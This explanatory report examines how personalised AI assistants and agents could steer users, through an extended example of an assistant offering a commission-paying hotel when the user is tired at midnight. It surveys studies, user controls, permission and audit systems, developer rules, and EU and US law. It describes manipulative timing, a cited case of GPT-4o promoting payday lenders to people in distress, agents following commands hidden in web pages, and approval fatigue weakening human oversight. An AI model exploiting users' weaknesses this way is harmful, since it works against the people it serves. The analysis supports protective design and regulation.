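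### Handing decisions to assistants

An assistant needs less persuasion to influence people who check its advice less. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether people stop listening to a bad adviser. The table shows how often three kinds of assistant persuaded people who disagreed with them, as people received feedback over four rounds.

| Assistant | First round | Fourth round |
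|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 80% | 95% |
| Mixed | 77% | 54% |
| Unhelpful | 56% | 35% |

People clearly learned from experience. But in a final round, where they were less sure of their own answers, even the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 61% of the time. Across all the assistants, 51% of answers in that round were correct before the conversation and 47% after it. Ana's position is harder than theirs because she rarely gets feedback. If the assistant books her a decent hotel, she never learns that a better one was available.

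Personalisation could make people rely on an assistant more, for example by making it seem to understand them. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that researchers have studied this link much less than the one between personalisation and persuasion. The best direct evidence comes from *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered the earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third had no information about the user.

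How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did change how people sought advice and shared information, and the two kinds had different effects. Akbulut and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. It also lasted only five days, which is very little time for a user model to develop or for someone to get into the habit of accepting the chatbot's suggestions.

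There is less evidence from ordinary use, and it varies greatly with the kind of decision. According to research that Akbulut and colleagues cite, people who talked with an AI for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships reported that they had followed its advice. In another study they cite, people did not follow an AI's moral advice blindly and were less willing to adopt it when the AI justified it badly.

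Few people ask an AI how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. Shopping seems different, since it is popular among users of Meta's Muse agent. But Meta hasn't said how often users change or reject the purchases Muse asks them to approve, so we can't tell whether they are letting Muse choose what to buy or only having it place the order.

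### The trial that is missing

An experiment would need four groups to measure how much a user model adds to an assistant's power to steer people. In a hotel-booking example, each letter below stands for the share of people who book the hotel that pays a commission.

| | Assistant serves the user | Assistant serves the commission |
|---|---|---|
| No user model | A | B |
| Detailed user model | C | D |

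The extra steering that comes from the user model is

(D − C) − (B − A)

The experiments so far fill in only parts of such a table. Sabour and colleagues compared C with D, using personality scores as the user model. The political studies compared B with D, using demographic facts or stated opinions. Comparing only B with D can mislead, because an assistant that knows Ana well might recommend the commission-paying hotel more often because it suits her.

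The trial would be large but feasible. If about one person in five books the commission-paying hotel, the trial would need roughly 8,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra 5 percentage points of steering. Meta's test of Love reactions involved far more than 8,000 conversations. University researchers would find the trial harder to run, since they would need access to people's real histories and would have to steer some of them towards worse purchases. They could reduce the harm by refunding the difference afterwards.

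The trial would also have to include unprompted suggestions from the assistant about ordinary things such as flights, meals and subscriptions, and measure what people buy and whether they regret it. It would have to run for most of a year or longer, because Ana books a trip only every few weeks and an assistant needs at least ten or so bookings to learn that she chooses differently at midnight.

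## What users, companies and laws can control

Until someone runs that trial, nobody can say how much a detailed user model adds to an assistant's power over Ana. She can still limit what the assistant collects, stores and does, and developers and lawmakers have also set limits. Many of these controls protect her data better than they protect her decisions. For example, the late-night offer of hotel B needs no leak or break-in. The operator earns a commission on the hotel, and the assistant lists it first when Ana is likely to book whatever comes first.

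### Before data leave the user's computer

Coco, the desktop assistant that learns from accepted and dismissed offers, can run its observer on the user's own machine, so that screenshots stay there and no company receives them. This takes a lot of computing, since new screenshots arrive every few seconds. Shao and colleagues reduced the load by dropping any screenshot that barely differs from the last one kept. Coco also waits to learn until the user is idle, making small corrections after a minute without activity and doing its full training in longer breaks.

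The researchers ran the observer on an RTX 5090, an expensive graphics card, and on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer built for AI. Nvidia, where most of them worked, sells both, and few people own either. A second model, which prepares the help that Coco offers, can search Coco's notes about the user. If that model runs in the cloud, the notes it retrieves leave the machine even though the screenshots don't. Such notes can reveal more than most screenshots, for example that Ana books the first hotel she sees after 11 p.m.

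Storing Ana's data on her own laptop wouldn't stop the assistant from offering her hotel B either. A choice model running there could pick midnight as the time for the offer as easily as one in a data centre could. The operator could collect its commission without ever seeing her bookings.

For assistants that run in the cloud, Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield. They trained three openly available models to predict what ChatGPT would save from a message. If the prediction is sensitive, the tool warns the user and suggests another wording. Instead of typing "I have diabetes, what should I eat on a long flight?", a user could ask what a person with diabetes should eat on a long flight. For more than 94% of the reworded messages, the memory ChatGPT would likely save no longer tied the sensitive fact to the user. The reworded messages also stayed close to the originals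 in meaning.

The predictions were only about 60% similar to the memories ChatGPT had actually saved, so the tool would miss some risks and raise some false alarms. It also works on one message at a time, but ten questions about diabetes suggest that the person asking has it, even if each is worded impersonally. The larger problem for Ana is that her booking times reveal her late-night habit, and rewording her messages can't hide them.

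### Reading and deleting what the assistant has stored

To delete something an assistant has saved, the user has to find every copy. The table shows what some of ChatGPT's controls do, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT brings the information up less | The chat, file or email it came from |
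| Deletes a chat | The chat is gone | Any saved memory that ChatGPT wrote from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalise answers | The original chat, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and the saved memories |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT can no longer open it | Past conversations that used its contents |

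To make ChatGPT forget that her sister lives in Lisbon, Ana would have to delete the memory, the chat in which she mentioned it, and any file or connected email that repeats it. An inferred trait is harder to remove because it has no single source. If she deletes "money is tight" but keeps the bookings that led to it, the assistant can infer it again. She would do better to correct the inference by telling the assistant that her employer caps her expenses.

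She also has to find the inference before she can correct it. ChatGPT's summary of what it remembers leaves out some details, and the list of sources under an answer may not include everything that shaped the answer. If a separate program ranks hotels and keeps its own choice model, that model may not appear in either place.

Ana can use temporary chats as a rough test of whether her user model affects the advice she gets. These chats never add to her memories, and if she selects "Unpersonalized" before starting, they don't use the existing ones. She could ask for a hotel in Lisbon in an ordinary chat and again in an unpersonalised one, then compare the answers. A difference would suggest that her user model affects the advice, though answers also vary by chance. If the commission put hotel B first for everybody, both answers would recommend it and the test wouldn't detect the commission's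 effect.

A user can also keep separate memories for separate areas of life. With ChatGPT's project-only memory, chats in a project can refer to each other, but chats inside and outside the project can't refer to one another. Ana could keep business travel in one project so that her employer's spending cap doesn't affect her holidays. She would have to start each conversation in the right place, and the separation wouldn't help with a habit that shows up within the travel project.

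The proposed Human Context Protocol would move memory out of the assistant. Users would keep their preferences in their own store and let each assistant read only the parts it needs, and they could withdraw access later. Ana could then change assistants without starting again, so operators would have more reason to fear losing her if they steered her. But withdrawing access can't erase what an assistant has already copied. A single store covering her health, money and family would also be more tempting to thieves than several partial ones.

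### Why a trained-in preference can't be deleted like a note

All these controls depend on the user model being made of separate pieces. Coco can learn from the same user reactions in two ways, only one of which produces separate pieces. One version writes rules in plain language, and deleting a rule removes it from the next prompt. The other adjusts a set of weights through training, and no single weight represents "offer help when she is comparing fares".

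Ana can't remove a booking from the weights by subtracting the change it made. Suppose a single weight represents her taste for cheap connections. It starts at 0, and each cheap booking moves it halfway to 1, so the first booking moves it to 0.5 and the second to 0.75. Subtracting the 0.5 that the first booking added leaves 0.25, but training on the second booking alone would have given 0.5. The first booking changed how far the second one moved the weight, so removing the first properly means training again without it. A language model has billions of weights, and each training example can change a large share of them.

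Coco at least keeps one person's weights separate from the original model, so Ana could delete all of hers, though she would also lose everything useful in them. She can't do this when a company trains a shared model on many people's conversations. "Machine unlearning" methods try to remove the influence of particular data with less computation than retraining, but they usually remove it only approximately, and it is hard to check that nothing is left.

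To keep their information out of a model, users have to opt out before the model is trained on it. OpenAI may use the chats and remembered information in personal accounts to improve its models while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Meta also lets Muse users opt out of training. They can tell Muse to "forget" something it has learned, but this wouldn't remove the information from a model that Meta had already trained on it.

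### Permissions, approvals and audit trails

Agents that can send emails and spend money need limits on what they do as well as on what they know. An OpenAI Dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. It has no access to other tools until a task requires one, and then it asks for access. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, found these requests natural and not annoying, and the app listed the Dot's recent actions. Users can write their own rules for a Dot, and a separate check runs before it acts (OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026)). Ortiz reported that in the United States, a Dot can make purchases for Plus subscribers through a feature called Wallet, once they approve them.

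Meta puts a second program, Sentinel, between Muse and the internet. When Muse tries to do something, Sentinel checks whether a permission covers it and, if not, asks the user. A Meta representative told the technology news site SiliconANGLE that Muse can't override the decision and never has access to real passwords. A permission can cover reading but not writing, and users can limit it to one task, service, transaction or period of time, as Axios reported. Ana could let such an agent read her email until she gets back from Lisbon, and it would then lose access automatically.

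These limits work well against an agent that goes beyond its instructions or follows a command hidden in a web page. Approvals are weaker because people get used to giving them. Meta's executives told Axios they were aware that asking about every small action can lead users to approve without thinking. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece by the software vendor Unless, cites Anthropic's measurements of a similar effect in its programming tool, Claude Code, where users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that rate isn't alarming by itself, but human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%.

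An automated check can catch a dangerous command, but it wouldn't block Ana's booking at hotel B, because booking a decent hotel within her budget breaks no rule. The approval request would reach her at midnight, when she is most likely to say yes. A rule she wrote herself, such as "don't suggest bookings after 10 p.m.", would help more if the agent followed it. But she would have to know about her habit to think of that rule.

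Muse also keeps an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do. In the hotel example, an ordinary trail would show that the assistant offered B at 11:40 p.m. and that Ana accepted. To expose the steering, it would also have to list the hotels the assistant considered, what each would have paid the operator, and why the assistant sent the message at that hour. Operators have most of this information, and Ana could check such a record quickly.

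The planned confidential version of Muse addresses a different risk, that Meta could look inside a user's virtual computer. Meta's policy forbids this, but the company technically could do it, as its executive David Singleton told Wired. In the confidential version, the virtual computer would run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the hardware designed to keep out even the machine's owner, and only the user would hold the key. This should keep Ana's conversations from Meta's staff and advertising systems. It wouldn't change what Muse does with those conversations, because Muse would still read everything and run on a model that Meta trained. It could even make steering harder to detect, because outside investigators couldn't inspect the conversations unless users shared them.

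### People who never signed up

Only Ana can use the controls described so far, even though the assistant also holds information about her sister, including which city she lives in and when she has guests, and can read her sister's emails to Ana. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raises the same concern about the families and employers of people who let an agent read their inbox and calendar. Ana's employer might object to an outside company learning its spending limits and the names of its clients.

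The General User Model's audit step is meant to screen out information that shouldn't reach the assistant, but it learns what is acceptable from the user's own habits. Ana may talk freely about her sister's divorce even if her sister doesn't want software to store it.

Under the GDPR, people may handle data about others for purely personal purposes, but this exemption doesn't cover the company running the assistant, so Ana's sister has rights against it. In principle, the company should tell her that it holds data about her, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort. If she asks for a copy, the company has to find notes in Ana's account that may call her only "User's sister", and hand them over without exposing Ana's private conversations. She is unlikely to ask, because she has no reason to know that the notes exist. Storing less would protect her better. For example, the assistant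 could delete her address once the trip is over.

### Rules that developers set for their models

AI developers also publish rules for how their models should treat users. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used in training its Claude models, tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, and that reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Ana is probably glad to leave fare comparisons to an assistant, but somebody who wants to learn to plan their own trips might not be.

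The constitution also forbids influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reasoning. Claude should suspect something is wrong if it wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. The constitution lets businesses that build products on Claude restrict what it does, for example by having it discuss only their own hotels, but they can't make it work against its users, such as by manipulating them with false urgency.

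OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The December 2025 version says the model must not steer users to pursue its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. It should also avoid sycophancy and support people's ties to the outside world instead of encouraging emotional reliance. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. The rule about agendas doesn't cover a commercial assistant that steers users to earn its operator a commission, because that agenda is the operator's, so the broader promise on manipulation has to cover that case.

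A model that follows either document should refuse an instruction to use Ana's tiredness to push hotel B on her. But the operator doesn't have to give that instruction. One program can choose when to message her, another can rank the hotels, and the language model may receive only a request to write a friendly message about the top result. As far as the model could tell, it would be breaking no rule. The products around models therefore need rules too.

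Written rules also don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI had already published a Model Spec when Maier and colleagues tested GPT-4o, and the model still promoted payday lenders to people in financial distress when a prompt told it to. Both documents are most useful as a standard that outsiders can test the model against. If a developer says its assistant doesn't manipulate people, researchers can check that claim.

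### What European law would do about hotel B

Ana pays in euros, so suppose she lives in the European Union. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates things about a person, such as their economic situation, preferences or behaviour. Both "money is tight" and a model of her late-night bookings fit the definition. The law allows profiling only with a legal basis, and it gives her several rights.

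| GDPR right | What Ana can demand | Effect on the offer of hotel B |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of the company's data about her | May reveal a stored inference about her habit, but doesn't stop the offer |
| Correction and erasure (Articles 16 and 17) | Correction of wrong data and, in some cases, deletion | Deleting booking times weakens the prediction until she makes more bookings |
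| Objection (Article 21) | An end to direct marketing that uses her data, including the profiling behind it | Stops the offer if it counts as direct marketing |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Protection from fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Probably none, because a hotel offer isn't serious enough |

The right to object is the strongest of these. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests" to process data can sometimes continue after an objection if it shows compelling reasons, but not when the processing is for direct marketing. The operator might argue that a hotel suggestion is part of the service Ana signed up for, but a paid promotion she never requested looks much more like marketing. To object, she would still have to know what the operator was doing, and the midnight offer depends on her not knowing.

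Article 22 could apply in worse cases. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities says that targeted advertising usually isn't serious enough to fall under it, but may be if the advertiser uses what it knows about a person's vulnerabilities. Their example is someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans. An assistant that inferred poverty from someone's bookings and then offered payday loans would come close to this.

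Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and thereby causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The operator doesn't have to intend the distortion, because the ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. It could therefore cover an assistant that learned to exploit Ana's tiredness without anyone planning it, but only if the technique counted as manipulative or deceptive.

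The late-night offer might meet every condition except the harm threshold, because Ana only ends up in a hotel she likes somewhat less. Under the Act, harm can build up over time, so years of steered bookings would make a stronger case than one weekend. But each booking would look trivial, and a regulator would have to show that they were part of the same pattern.

A second ban in Article 5 covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Being tired at midnight is not one of these, and the ban also requires significant harm. The payday loans would fit both conditions better, because poverty is an economic situation and expensive debt can do serious damage.

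Ordinary consumer law is less strict. If Ana searches for hotels and hotel B has paid for a higher position, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids the operator from hiding this. EU lawmakers made clear that a higher commission can count as payment. If the assistant contacts her first, there is no search, but the directive also treats hidden commercial intent as misleading when it is likely to affect a consumer's decision. The undisclosed offer is therefore probably illegal already. The operator could fix this by adding a clear label, and could then still show the offer at midnight unless a court found the timing itself unfair.

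The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission published on 11 November 2026 to replace the directive, would go further. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. Article 10 would forbid any trader to design or run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The Digital Services Act already contains a similarly worded ban, but it applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that other EU laws cover. Under the proposal, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread violations.

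Unlike the AI Act, Article 10 doesn't require significant harm, so it would fit hotel B best, assuming that courts treat the order and timing of an assistant's suggestions as part of an interface's design. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. The proposal could then cover designs that keep people scrolling, even if they buy nothing. But they leave open whether it protects people well enough when AI agents are involved.

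Other parts of the proposal are narrower. It would recognise that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable, but only if they are "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", and ordinary tiredness may not qualify. Its limits on targeted advertising cover minors and sensitive data such as health. It omits a wider ban, supported in the Commission's impact assessment, on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. Its ban on harmful personalised prices would protect only people the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors or vulnerable. That ban wouldn't help Ana, because Hotel B charges her the same price as everyone else.

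*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. Domínguez de Olazábal advises European Digital Rights, which has campaigned for stricter rules. The objection is especially strong for steering by an assistant, because people can't complain about a better hotel they never saw. Even if the law passes unchanged, it would apply only 12 months after it enters into force.

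### What American law would do

If Ana lived in the United States, her protection would depend mainly on consumer law and on which state she lived in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, including leaving out facts that would matter to a reasonable customer. Under its endorsement guides, recommenders should disclose financial connections that people wouldn't expect. Presenting hotel B as neutral advice while earning a commission would therefore risk FTC action. As in Europe, a clear label would remove most of that risk.

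The FTC can also act against unfair practices if it shows a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Its long-standing policy is that a small harm to many people can be substantial. That policy suits the hotel case better than the AI Act's threshold does, because if an operator steers a million travellers and each loses €10, the total is €10 million. The operator would reply that Ana could have avoided the loss by comparing hotels. The FTC would have to show that she couldn't reasonably have done so, for example because the assistant hid the commission and made the offer when she was unlikely to compare. It wouldn't have to prove that the operator intended this.

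California residents can see, correct and delete personal information held by larger businesses, and the law counts inferences about a person's preferences and behaviour as personal information. Residents can also stop a business from selling their data or sharing it for advertising across different companies' sites. Neither opt-out prevents an assistant from using Ana's own history to choose what it recommends to her. Texas's ban on manipulative AI, in force since January 2026, covers only systems that intentionally encourage self-harm, violence or crime.

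Proving any of these cases would require internal records, such as the commission on each hotel and the results of tests on when to send offers. A regulator can demand these records, though Ana can't. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. A similar order could require companies that run travel assistants to disclose whether they time offers to Ana based on how carefully she chooses at different hours.
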